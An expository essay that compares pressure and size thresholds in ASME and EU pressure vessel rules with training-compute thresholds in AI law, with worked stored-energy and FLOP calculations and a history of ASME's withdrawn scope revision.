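# Size-and-pressure thresholds in pressure vessel codes and compute thresholds in AI regulation

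## What a scope threshold does, and what pressure, volume and compute measure

A pressure vessel is a closed container that holds gas or liquid at a pressure well above that of the surrounding air. Examples include air compressor tanks, propane cylinders and reactors in chemical plants. When a vessel bursts, its contents expand suddenly, and the blast and flying metal can kill people nearby, so governments require makers to design, test and certify vessels to published rules. The main American code exempts vessels that hold no more than 15 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure or measure no more than six inches across, and the European directive bases its thresholds largely on pressure multiplied by volume.

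AI laws now contain similar thresholds. To train an AI model, computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Legislators use that amount to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and US laws combine a higher threshold, 10^26, with the developer's revenue or spending.

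The size and pressure limits in vessel codes and the compute limits in AI regulation are scope thresholds, numbers used to decide whether a rule applies at all. Whether a count of arithmetic operations can set the scope of AI rules the way size and pressure do for vessel rules depends on how closely each number tracks the danger, how each goes out of date, and what happens when jurisdictions (the states, countries or unions whose law applies) set different thresholds. Vessel engineers and AI lawyers have mostly written about their own thresholds without referring to each other's, so the comparison has to start from the codes, the statutes and some physics.

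### Why rules have a lower limit

A bottle of fizzy water is physically a pressure vessel, but no inspectorate could certify every bottle, and hardly anyone would be safer if it did. Much of the cost of an inspection is the same for a small tank as for a big one, because someone still has to travel to the site, read the drawings and file a certificate. Kaplow (2017) observes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that legislators often exempt small firms from regulation on similar grounds, because large operations comply more cheaply for their size. Regulators also have limited staff. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, treats the regulator's resources as a constraint on where a compute threshold can be set, alongside the aims of the law and the costs to developers.

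Danger is hard to measure in advance, so drafters set limits on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age. A state that sets the age at sixteen wants responsible drivers, and it uses age because age is easy to check. The rule bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well and allows some seventeen-year-olds who drive badly, so Schauer calls it both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A safety rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless things and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones.

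Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a vessel code applies from a lower pressure, inspectors check more tanks that would never have hurt anyone, and if it applies from a higher one, some tanks that will burst go uninspected. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the same tradeoff for AI models. To reduce both kinds of error, a drafter needs a better proxy or a second measurement.

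Where to set a threshold on a given proxy depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and so on what the rule requires of things above the threshold. A drafter can set it low if crossing it only triggers a closer look, because a false alarm then leads to some paperwork, but a false alarm does more harm if crossing it triggers a ban. This is much of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as an initial filter to alert a regulator to a model, and tests of the model itself to determine what safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

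A threshold saves effort only if officials apply it even where it gives the wrong answer. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one whose orders are to ensure safe driving. The second officer could judge every driver correctly, but would have to assess each one individually. Schauer also notes that a rule that covers too much may be easier for an official to correct than one that covers too little. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog, whereas stretching the rule to keep out bears looks more like an assertion of new authority. The same difference applies to pressure vessels and AI models. Waiving the rules for a harmless tank is a minor concession, but a regulator who wants to cover an exempt product below the published limit needs a power that the legislature has already written into law.

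People also respond to limits. Kaplow models a rule that applies only to firms whose output exceeds a set quantity. In the case of most interest, the most productive firms accept regulation, firms in the middle hold their output at the limit, and the least productive would have stayed below it anyway. Kaplow shows that the firms in the middle do not necessarily defeat the rule, because a firm that shrinks to escape regulation does more harm per unit but makes fewer units. In the model, the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

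A vessel maker who gets under the limit by reducing volume also reduces stored energy, but one who sells several exempt tanks in place of a single regulated tank may not reduce it at all. For AI, Heim and Koessler argue that compute is fairly hard to game, since a developer who cuts training compute generally ends up with a less capable model. They make this conditional on the architecture and training algorithm staying the same, which matters a good deal because developers keep improving both.

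### Pressure, volume and stored energy

A vessel's capacity to do damage depends first on its stored energy, the energy its contents would release if it burst. For a gas, engineers usually estimate this by treating the burst as an expansion so quick that no heat flows in from outside:

E = PV/(γ − 1) × [1 − (P₀/P)^((γ − 1)/γ)]

Here P is the absolute pressure in the vessel, measured from vacuum, V is the internal volume, and P₀ is atmospheric pressure. The symbol γ is the ratio of the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume, which is 1.4 for air. The term PV/(γ − 1) is the thermal energy of the gas, and the bracket is the share of that energy that becomes work as the pressure drops to P₀. An appendix from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), prescribes this formula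 for engineers who test equipment with compressed gas.

For example, the air in a 100-litre tank at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure (about 11 bar absolute) has a thermal energy of 1.1 million pascals × 0.1 cubic metres ÷ 0.4, or roughly 275 kilojoules. The bracketed term is 0.49, so the stored energy is about 136 kilojoules, equivalent to about 32 grams of TNT by ASME's conversion factor.

The same tank filled with cold water at the same pressure stores far less energy, because water barely compresses and so expands very little when the pressure is released. NIST's *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, the rules for high-pressure experiments at a US government neutron laboratory, gives the stored energy of a liquid below its boiling point as half the compressibility times the square of the pressure times the volume. With a compressibility of about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal,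 the water stores about 23 joules, which is about 1/6,000 of what the air stores and roughly enough energy to lift a two-kilogram bag of flour a little over a metre.

Many vessel rules use the pressure-volume product, which is pressure multiplied by internal volume, in bar-litres or psi-cubic feet. Every vessel in the table below has a product of 1,000 bar-litres, with pressure measured relative to atmospheric pressure.

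| Contents | Volume | Pressure above atmospheric | Stored energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1,000 litres | 1 bar | about 90 kJ |
| Air | 100 litres | 10 bar | about 136 kJ |
| Air | 10 litres | 100 bar | about 185 kJ |
| Cold water | 100 litres | 10 bar | about 0.023 kJ |

Across a hundredfold range of pressure, the air vessels differ in stored energy by a factor of about two, so the product of pressure and volume is a serviceable proxy for stored energy when comparing vessels of a single gas. An inspector who does not know whether a tank holds air or water can infer very little about its stored energy from the product. Temperature also matters, because water hot enough to boil at atmospheric pressure partly flashes into steam when a vessel opens, and the liquid formula no longer applies.

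Pressure alone is a worse guide to stored energy. NIST lists a small laboratory cell that works at 10 kilobar, nearly 10,000 times atmospheric pressure, and gives its stored energy as 14,507 joules. A garden grill's propane tank stores 47,460 joules from the expansion of its gas alone.

The laboratory avoids this problem by setting its limits on energy directly. An experiment below 1,356 joules needs no formal approval. The person responsible for high-pressure work reviews experiments between that figure and 16,270 joules, and anything higher goes to a hazard committee. The 100-litre air tank holds eight times the upper limit, while the same tank full of cold water falls far below the lower one. The lower limit still separates similar everyday objects in a way that looks arbitrary. By NIST's figures, a road bike tyre holds 1,112 joules and would need no approval, while a mountain bike tyre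 holds 3,024 and would need a review.

Stored energy is itself a proxy for danger. The neutron laboratory's energy limits don't account for flammability, so experiments with that risk need a separate assessment, and a poisonous gas can kill even at low pressure. The laboratory can still use energy limits because its staff know what each experiment contains, but a general vessel code has to cover tanks whose contents may change several times in their working lives. Its drafters have a practical reason to prefer internal dimensions and design pressure, the pressure a vessel is designed to hold, because the maker fixes both before building the vessel.

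### Training compute and how to count it

The corresponding quantity for an AI model is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A compute threshold like the one in the EU Act applies to the total, regardless of how fast the developer reached it.

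There are two ways to arrive at the total, and the European Commission (2025) covers both in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

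The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

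Meta disclosed the inputs needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. Six × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the paper's figure.

The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts utilisation at 38 to 43 per cent. Thirty-one million hours is about 1.1 × 10^11 seconds; at 40 per cent utilisation, that is roughly 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth higher than the count from parameters and tokens. Part of the gap probably comes from the rule of six, which ignores some of the computation used to relate distant parts of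 a long text. When Erben and colleagues included such details for the same model, they got 4.06 × 10^25. Either method puts Llama 3.1 405B above the EU's threshold and below 10^26, so the discrepancy would not change its legal status, but it could change that of a model within a few per cent of a limit.

The rule of six also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The usual adjustment is to count only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for the models it compares.

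The better method depends on who is counting. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, prefers to count operations from the model's design, because hardware estimates usually require assumptions (*Estimation*). Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works with any training technique and does not require companies to disclose their model's architecture or the size of its dataset, which many guard closely. They also recommend that developers report both figures, so that a large discrepancy would prompt questions. Their approach seems sounder for a legal limit, because whoever supplies the figure has an interest in keeping it low.

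The harder disputes are about what to count in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because tuning a model afterwards usually took around 1 per cent as much compute when they wrote. A recital to the EU Act also counts later tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments and abandoned versions, because they argue that these advance the field as a whole more than the abilities of any one model. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts. None of these approaches counts it when users run the model after release.

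A training compute total also omits the quality of the data and the training method, much as a pressure-volume product omits the contents of the tank. But an engineer who knows what a tank contains can calculate its stored energy approximately. The nearest equivalents for AI are scaling laws, statistical curves that relate training compute to how well a model predicts the next token of a text, but these do not predict how much harm the model could do.

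## The American code's 15 psi and six-inch limits

On 20 March 1905 a steam boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey wooden building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 150. ASME's members had been discussing uniform ways to test boilers since the 1880s, but had no power to impose them. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that the society assembled a five-person Board of Boiler Rules six months after an incident in 1906. The board drafted a brief document, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. In 1914 ASME produced the first edition of its Boiler Code.

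The Massachusetts rules already contained pressure figures, including a maximum operating pressure of 25 pounds per square inch (psi) for cast-iron boiler systems. The 15 psi figure in the modern code instead determines which vessels the rules cover, and vessels at or below it are exempt.

Section VIII of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code contains the rules for pressure vessels other than ordinary boilers. It has three divisions, and industry uses Division 1 most, according to *Assessment of Safety Equivalency* (Antaki, 2024), an engineer's comparison of the American and European construction standards. Division 1 covers the materials, design, fabrication and testing of new vessels. It does not cover periodic inspection or repair of vessels already in use, so its scope thresholds determine only how a vessel has to be built.

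### Two separate limits

Division 1 opens with a list of the vessels outside its scope. The list in ASME (2010) includes any vessel with a design pressure of 15 psi or less, whatever its size, and any vessel whose inside diameter, width, height or cross-section diagonal is six inches or less, whatever its length or pressure. Fifteen psi is about one bar, roughly the pressure at the bottom of a ten-metre column of water.

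Division 1 covers a vessel only if its pressure is above 15 psi and it is more than six inches across. This is a two-part threshold, meaning that two quantities must both exceed their limits for the code to apply. A high value of one doesn't make up for a low value of the other, so a vessel exactly six inches across stays outside the code however long it is and however much pressure it holds.

Division 1 can exclude a vessel whose pressure-volume product is much larger than that of a vessel it includes. For example, it excludes a cylinder six inches across and 20 feet long with a design pressure of 1,000 psi, which has a volume of 3.93 cubic feet and a product of about 3,900 psi-cubic feet. But it includes a cylinder seven inches across and one foot long with a design pressure of 16 psi, which has a volume of 0.27 cubic feet and a product of about 4 psi-cubic feet.

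The exempt cylinder's product is therefore about 900 times that of the covered one. If both held air, the stored-energy formula would give about 1.4 megajoules for the exempt cylinder and 760 joules for the covered one, which is less than NIST's figure for a road bike tyre.

The 15 psi limit has a similar gap at the other end of the size range. The code exempts a 10,000-cubic-foot tank at exactly 15 psi, even though its pressure times its volume is 150,000 psi-cubic feet. The code also takes the design pressure at the top of the vessel, so the weight of any liquid inside does not count toward the limit. If that tank were 30 feet high and full of water, the pressure at the bottom would be about 13 psi higher than at the top, and the tank would still be exempt.

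In return, the two limits are easy to apply. Anyone can measure a vessel's width with a ruler, and a gauge reading above 15 psi is enough to show that the design pressure is over the limit, because nobody should run a vessel above its design pressure. A lower reading is less conclusive, since the vessel may be running below its design pressure. Nobody has to work out the volume of an awkward shape or know what the vessel will hold. A maker, buyer or insurer can tell from the first sketch whether the code will apply.

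For a plain cylinder, though, measuring the diameter is only slightly easier than finding the volume, which takes one more measurement and a multiplication. The six-inch rule also gives designers an odd incentive to keep vessels narrow, because they can then add length or pressure without bringing the vessel under the code.

Even the six-inch limit can be hard to apply. Refrigeration engineers use the same limit in their own safety standard, which sets separate requirements for refrigerant vessels of six inches or less. Such a vessel can qualify through a listing by an approved testing laboratory or an ASME mark, among other routes, according to the standard as quoted by ASHRAE (2020), the American society for heating and refrigeration engineers. ASHRAE later received a request for an interpretation about plate heat exchangers, which are stacks of metal plates with fluid running through the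 gaps between them. The gaps are often less than six inches wide even when the whole unit is much bigger, and local officials have to decide whether the unit counts as a small vessel. The wording is unclear because it lists diameter, width, height "or" diagonal, and a broad, flat container may be under six inches in only one of those directions.

### Where the code does combine pressure with volume

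Elsewhere in the same introduction, the drafters did consider pressure and volume together. ASME allows some smaller vessels within the scope of Division 1 to skip examination by an independent inspector, provided that they meet every other requirement. The maker marks them "UM" instead of the usual "U". The concession is not open to vessels with quick-opening closures, or to those whose welds the code requires the maker to X-ray in full. For the rest, it depends on three pairs of limits:

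| Maximum volume | Maximum design pressure | Product at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cubic feet | 250 psi | 1,250 psi-cubic feet |
| 3 cubic feet | 350 psi | 1,050 psi-cubic feet |
| 1.5 cubic feet | 600 psi | 900 psi-cubic feet |

Manufacturers may interpolate linearly between these points, so a four-cubic-foot vessel qualifies up to 300 psi. The product of pressure and volume at the limit falls as pressure rises, as it should if the aim is to hold stored energy steady. For vessels full of air, the stored energy at the three points is about 360, 320 and 300 kilojoules.

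The code expects makers to measure a vessel's volume to determine who must inspect it, but ignores volume in determining whether the vessel is covered at all. The exempt 20-foot cylinder has a pressure-volume product more than three times the largest in the table. If it were an inch wider, it would be covered and would need an independent inspector.

The inspection limits also apply to each vessel separately, even when a maker joins ten of them into one assembly.

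### The product behind the two limits

ASME's *Scope Revision Announcement* (2014) traces the six-inch and 15 psi limits to an attempt to set the code's scope by multiplying a vessel's pressure by its volume. In the 1940s, a special committee prepared a revision to restrict the code to vessels with a product above 60 psi-cubic feet, or about 117 bar-litres. AHRI, a trade body for makers of heating and cooling equipment, says the six-inch exemption has been in the code since at least the 1940s, though it does not know which edition introduced it.

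For some common shapes, the simple limits and the product agree fairly well. A tube six inches across and three feet long reaches 59 psi-cubic feet at 100 psi, just under the committee's figure of 60. At 15 psi, a vessel reaches 60 when it holds four cubic feet, about 30 US gallons. The limits and the product diverge for long tubes, high pressures and large low-pressure tanks, because the six-inch limit doesn't restrict length or pressure and the 15 psi limit doesn't restrict volume. The 20-foot cylinder has about 65 times the product at which the committee wanted coverage to begin.

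An early version of the scope may have followed the product of pressure and volume more closely. Accuris, a company that sells technical standards, says that Section VIII originally applied to vessels over six inches in diameter, over 1.5 feet in volume (presumably cubic feet) and over 30 psi. If a vessel had to exceed all three figures, the smallest product covered would have been about 45 psi-cubic feet. The seven-inch cylinder would have been exempt because both its volume and its pressure were too low. The 20-foot cylinder would still have been exempt because it is too narrow.

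Width affects safety in a way that the product does not reflect. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress pulling the wall apart is roughly the pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the wall's thickness. At 1,000 psi, a quarter-inch wall carries a stress of about 12,000 psi in a cylinder six inches across and about 48,000 psi in one two feet across, which is enough to stretch common vessel steels permanently. A narrow vessel is therefore easier to make strong enough. This gives the six-inch rule some support, but only some, because someone still has to choose an adequate wall and weld it properly, and the construction rules exist to check that work.

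### The attempt to replace the six-inch rule

ASME has considered going back to a measure that tracks the danger more closely. In 2007, during a rewrite of Division 2, the part of Section VIII that relies on more detailed design analysis, there was a proposal to replace the scope and its exemptions with a formula based on stored energy. In January 2011 the Section VIII committee asked for a task group to revise the scope of Division 1 using a relationship between pressure and volume.

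The task group's answer, which ASME presented to manufacturers and users at a public meeting in Orlando in November 2014, was to keep the 15 psi limit and replace the six-inch rule with a product. A vessel would be in scope if its design pressure exceeded 15 psi and its pressure-volume product exceeded 90 psi-cubic feet, about 176 bar-litres. ASME called this slightly larger than the original figure, although it is half as large again. The proposal reverses the result for both cylinders:

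| Vessel | Product (psi-cubic feet) | 15 psi and six-inch limits | 2014 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inches across, 20 feet long, 1,000 psi | about 3,900 | left out | included |
| Seven inches across, one foot long, 16 psi | about 4 | included | left out |
| 10,000 cubic feet, 15 psi | 150,000 | left out | left out |

ASME wanted to define more clearly which vessels the committee had in mind when it wrote the rules, and to bring the code closer to other countries' standards. It also argued that the existing design and fabrication rules were already adequate for the vessels on the exempt list. It expected little or no immediate effect in most places, because a majority of states already had rules stricter than the code's scope.

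The new product would have applied regardless of what the vessel contained, and the task group also wanted to end two exemptions for water. One covers vessels that hold water at up to 300 psi and 210°F, including those with a cushion of air. The other covers hot-water storage tanks up to certain limits of size, heat input and temperature. Both exemptions stop at 210°F, two degrees below water's boiling point at sea level, so they cover only water that stores very little energy. Their drafters had, in effect, taken account of the contents, and ending the exemptions would have made the code track stored energy less closely.

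The proposal did not make it into the 2015 edition, and ASME was still working on the scope a decade later. In *What's New for 2025 in Asme Section Viii*, a conference talk abstract, Roberts, the chair of the Section VIII committee, lists the end of the six-inch rule and the main water exemption among the changes due in the 2025 edition. By then, equipment makers had organised against the idea. AHRI says the proposal would remove the six-inch exemption and both water exemptions entirely. Unless another minimum replaced the six-inch rule, even a very small vessel would come into scope once it exceeded 15 psi.

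Compressed Air Best Practices' *ASME Announces Public Review for Boiler Pressure Vessel Code Scope Proposal* reports the industry's objections. Opponents predicted higher equipment costs, production delays, a shortage of trained inspectors and trouble repairing units already in use. They also said the change lacked technical justification. The companies objecting would have had to pay for certification, but their last argument has some force. ASME's 2014 announcement gives consistency and clarity as the reasons for the change and contains no accident figures for narrow vessels or water tanks.

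ACHR News' *HARDI*, a trade-press report, notes that safety standards from Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, already covered the vessels and water heaters exempt from Section VIII. For those products, the change would have meant different rules and a different inspector, so the gain in safety depended on how much better ASME's rules were than the existing ones.

The objectors won on 7 February 2025. HARDI's *HVACR Industry Celebrates Major Victory as ASME Removes Proposed Code Change* (2025), a press release from a distributors' association, announced that ASME would leave the change, Proposal 07-245, out of the 2025 edition. ASME published that edition in July, and the catalogue description of *BPVC Section VIII* (2025) still gives the scope of Division 1 as pressures above 15 psi. The six-inch rule also appears to be unchanged. The evidence is the withdrawal and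 CEI's *What's New in ASME Section VIII 2025*, a training company's detailed list of the revisions, which includes new flange equations and renumbered paragraphs but no change to the scope limits.

The six-inch rule therefore remains in place despite a proposal that would have served its original purpose better. Manufacturers had designed and certified products around the old limit for decades. Changing it would have imposed immediate costs on them, while any benefit would have been a small reduction in the risk of injury for each of many people.

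### What makes the limits binding

ASME is a private society, and its code has no legal force of its own. Whether a vessel has to comply depends on the law where it is installed. In February 2008, ASME's committee answered a question about whether a maker has to put the code's symbol on equipment that fits the listed exemptions only in part or not at all. It replied that the code "does not mandate the application of the ASME Code symbol" to anything. ASME reprinted this reply, Interpretation VIII-1-07-43, with the 2014 proposal.

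The law can cover more or fewer vessels than the code does. A state could require the 20-foot cylinder to meet Division 1 even though the code leaves it out, and in a place with no pressure vessel law, nobody would have to certify the seven-inch one. ASME also lets a maker put the symbol on an exempt vessel that meets all the applicable requirements.

Governments usually make the code legally binding by adopting it by name. Rhode Island's regulations incorporate the 2025 edition, according to the state Department of Labor and Training's *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspection*. A federal shipping rule, *Adoption of Division 1 of Section VIII of the ASME BPVC* (eCFR), requires pressure vessels to follow Section VIII in design, construction and inspection.

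ASME uses the word "scope" in two senses. One is the physical boundary of a vessel, such as the first welded joint where a pipe attaches. The other is the equipment that the committee considered when it wrote the rules, which also determines what kinds of experts sit on the committee. The 15 psi and six-inch limits are part of the scope in this second sense, so they do not mean that the committee found everything below them safe. But ASME acknowledges that jurisdictions, owners and users have often relied on the list to decide which vessels need a stamp. That may be why the task group could expect little effect from a change that manufacturers fought so hard. The task group was counting the states with stricter rules of their own, while the manufacturers were presumably worried about everyone who used ASME's list as it stood.

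Some jurisdictions write the numbers into their own law, so a revision by ASME would not change them there. One jurisdiction's exemptions, listed in a synopsis of local laws from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of chief inspectors, include the six-inch limit, five cubic feet at 250 psi, and 1.5 cubic feet at 600 psi. In ASME's code, the last two limits only excuse a vessel from independent inspection, but in that jurisdiction they exempt it from the rules completely.

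## The European directive's pressure-volume product

European law has long used the kind of measure that ASME's task group proposed in 2014. *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which engineers usually call the Pressure Equipment Directive, sorts most vessels by pressure multiplied by volume, with different limits for different contents. It replaced a 1997 directive that had the same limits. Unlike ASME's code, it is law in its own right, and member states must keep noncompliant equipment off the market.

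### Where the full requirements begin

The directive applies only above a design pressure of 0.5 bar, about half of ASME's 15 psi. Above that floor, a vessel has to meet a list of "essential safety requirements" for design, materials, manufacture and testing if it exceeds the limits for its contents:

| Contents | Size and product | Or pressure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, Group 1 (dangerous) | above 1 litre and 25 bar-litres | above 200 bar |
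| Gas, Group 2 (other) | above 1 litre and 50 bar-litres | above 1,000 bar |
| Liquid, Group 1 | above 1 litre and 200 bar-litres | above 500 bar |
| Liquid, Group 2 | above 10 bar and 10,000 bar-litres | above 1,000 bar |

Group 1 consists mainly of explosive, flammable, oxidising and acutely toxic substances, as EU chemicals law defines them. It also includes any fluid in a vessel that may get hotter than the fluid's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. Group 2 covers all other fluids, including steam.

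The sorting can give surprising results, as *PED classification of substances as Group 1 or Group 2* (Edley, 2026) shows. Propylene glycol is not on the EU's list of hazardous chemicals, but it belongs in Group 1 if the vessel may reach 150°C, because that is above its flash point of about 99°C. Dimethylformamide, a solvent with four official hazard codes, belongs in Group 2 at 50°C because none of those codes counts under the directive.

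The limit for harmless liquids is 200 times the limit for harmless gases because a cold liquid stores little energy. The difference in stored energy is even larger. A five-litre bottle of argon at 10 bar stores about 5,100 joules but does not have to meet the full requirements, because it is exactly at the limit of 50 bar-litres and does not exceed it. A 1,000-litre tank of cold water at 11 bar has to meet them, although it stores only about 280 joules.

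The directive treats a liquid as a gas if its vapour pressure at the vessel's maximum temperature is more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure, because hot liquids can flash into vapour. Water reaches this threshold a little above 110°C. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines related to the Pressure Equipment Directive 2014/68/EU (PED)* (2015), a tank that holds both air and water is also subject to the gas limits, with its whole volume counted as gas. This exaggerates the danger of a tank nearly full of water, but it means nobody has to predict the water level.

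The European Union settles some cases by name instead. The directive excludes fizzy drink bottles, tyres and heating radiators, along with beer kegs and similar drinks containers of up to 7 bar and 500 bar-litres. A 50-litre keg at 7 bar has a product of 350 bar-litres, seven times the usual limit for a harmless gas. But every portable fire extinguisher, diver's air bottle and pressure cooker must meet the essential requirements, however small, presumably because people use them at close range.

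### Very high and very low pressures

The separate pressure limits for gases make a difference only to vessels of one litre or less, because anything larger passes 25 or 50 bar-litres long before it reaches 200 or 1,000 bar. Their effect is easiest to see by comparing the directive with a simpler rule that covered every vessel of Group 1 gas above 25 bar-litres and no others:

| Vessel of Group 1 gas | Product | 25 bar-litres alone | Directive's full requirements |
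|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 litres at 150 bar | 75 bar-litres | apply | do not apply |
| 0.1 litres at 240 bar | 24 bar-litres | do not apply | apply |
| 100,000 litres at 0.01 bar | 1,000 bar-litres | apply | do not apply |

Stored energy does not explain why the directive treats the two small vessels differently. If both held hydrogen, the half-litre vessel would store about 14 kilojoules and the 0.1-litre vessel less than 5, yet only the smaller vessel has to meet the full requirements.

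A more likely explanation is that high pressure makes a vessel harder to build safely. At 240 bar, a tiny vessel needs walls as thick, relative to its width, as a huge one does. Its threads and seals also have to hold, and a pinhole leak can produce a jet strong enough to break skin. The pressure-volume product indicates how much damage a burst would do, but it is a poor guide to how likely the vessel is to fail. At moderate pressures, the one-litre minimum spares the makers of many small components the cost of certification.

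At the other extreme, the product can be large even when the pressure is very low. A pressure of 0.01 bar, the pressure exerted by ten centimetres of water, gives the same product in a 100,000-litre tank as 100 bar does in a ten-litre bottle. If the gas is flammable, the tank may well be a fire hazard, but rules about the strength of its walls would do little to prevent a fire. The directive's 0.5 bar floor leaves such tanks to other laws.

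### Duties that rise in steps

The maker of a vessel above 0.5 bar but within the other limits must still follow the "sound engineering practice" of a member state and supply adequate instructions under Article 4(3). The directive does not define sound engineering practice. No outside body checks the result, and the *Pressure Equipment Directive Category and Module Decision Flowchart* (2026) from LRQA, an inspection company, lists the inspector's responsibility at this level as "None".

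Under this directive, the maker may not put the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, on such a vessel. According to the European Commission, the ban applies even if the maker volunteers for a stricter procedure. ASME, by contrast, lets makers put its symbol on exempt vessels that meet its rules. The European ban stops buyers from mistaking a lightly regulated vessel for a certified one, and it may stop them from insisting on certificates that the law does not require.

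Member states may not restrict the sale of these vessels because of pressure risks if the vessels comply with Article 4(3). A government that considers 25 bar-litres too high therefore cannot require certification at 15. It can still set rules for how people use the equipment, and it must act against a particular product that turns out to be dangerous.

Above the limits, the directive divides vessels into four categories. DTI's *Pressure Equipment* (2005), a guide to the 1997 directive from what was then Britain's trade ministry, reproduces the charts that makers use to find the category. For gas vessels larger than one litre, the boundaries are as follows, in bar-litres:

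| Level | Group 1 gas | Group 2 gas | Role of an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound engineering practice | up to 25 | up to 50 | none |
| Category I | 25 to 50 | 50 to 200 | none |
| Category II | 50 to 200 | 200 to 1,000 | monitors final checks or approves a quality system |
| Category III | 200 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 | also examines the design, or approves a quality system that includes design |
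| Category IV | above 1,000 | above 3,000 | examines the design and checks production more closely |

A vessel exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower level. Group 2 gas vessels at 4 bar or less do not go above category III, however large they are. The six-inch-wide, 20-foot cylinder that ASME's code exempts has a product of about 7,700 bar-litres, so it would be in category IV with any gas inside.

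In category I, the maker compiles a technical file, controls its own production, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. From category II upwards, a notified body, which is an inspection organisation appointed by a member state, must also take part. The maker can usually choose among several procedures. In category IV, for example, the options include having the notified body verify every vessel, or having it examine the design and audit a full quality system.

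Some technical requirements also get stricter in higher categories. A manufacturer producing category I vessels in series may pressure-test a sample instead of every vessel. From category II upward, an independent organisation has to approve the welders and their procedures, and from category III it also has to approve the people who check the welds by methods such as X-ray.

The steps reduce the harm done by putting the lowest limit in the wrong place. When a hydrogen vessel goes from 25 to 26 bar-litres, its maker has more paperwork and a list of requirements to meet, but doesn't need an inspector. The drafters could therefore start the full requirements well below the 176 or so bar-litres in ASME's 2014 proposal. The steps also spread out the incentive Kaplow describes to shrink a product, since crossing any one boundary adds only part of the burden.

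At one point, a small increase in pressure or volume skips categories I and II. A one-litre vessel of hydrogen at 200 bar needs only sound engineering practice, but a one-litre vessel at 201 bar or a 1.1-litre vessel at 200 bar is in category III. A maker could join ten one-litre bottles at 200 bar into a single unit holding 2,000 bar-litres. The rules for assemblies apply only if at least one component exceeds the limits by itself, so this unit could fall outside those rules, whereas a single ten-litre vessel at the same pressure would be in category IV.

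The charts also stop at 0.1 litres. If a vessel of that size or smaller exceeds the pressure limits, the European Commission lets its maker choose any of the procedures, including the one for category I, which involves no outside body. Slightly larger vessels at the same pressure go into category III or IV.

### The same vessel with argon and with hydrogen

A vessel with a volume of 24 litres and a design pressure of 10 bar has a pressure-volume product of 240 bar-litres. If it holds air or nitrogen, it may fall under a different law, the Simple Pressure Vessels Directive. That directive covers series-made welded vessels for those two gases, subject to conditions on materials and size, according to CECheck's compliance guide *Simple Pressure Vessels Directive (SPVD) 2014/29/EU* (2026).

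Suppose the maker intends the vessel for argon, which is neither flammable nor toxic and so belongs in Group 2. (Argon can suffocate people by displacing air, but that does not affect the grouping.) The vessel is larger than one litre and its product of 240 bar-litres is above 50, so the full requirements apply. Because the product is between 200 and 1,000 bar-litres, the vessel is in category II. A notified body will monitor the final checks or approve the maker's quality system, but it does not have to examine the design.

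Now suppose the maker intends the same vessel for hydrogen, a flammable gas in Group 1. The product is still 240 bar-litres, but for Group 1 gases the range from 200 to 1,000 is category III. The maker has to either submit the design for examination or get approval for a quality system that covers both design and production.

By the stored-energy formula, the argon would release about 24 kilojoules in a burst and the hydrogen about 32. The risk of fire justifies a separate category better than this small difference does. The vessel holds about 22 grams of hydrogen at room temperature, and burning it would release about 2.6 megajoules, some 80 times the energy stored by the pressure. The higher category brings closer checks, which make the gas less likely to escape.

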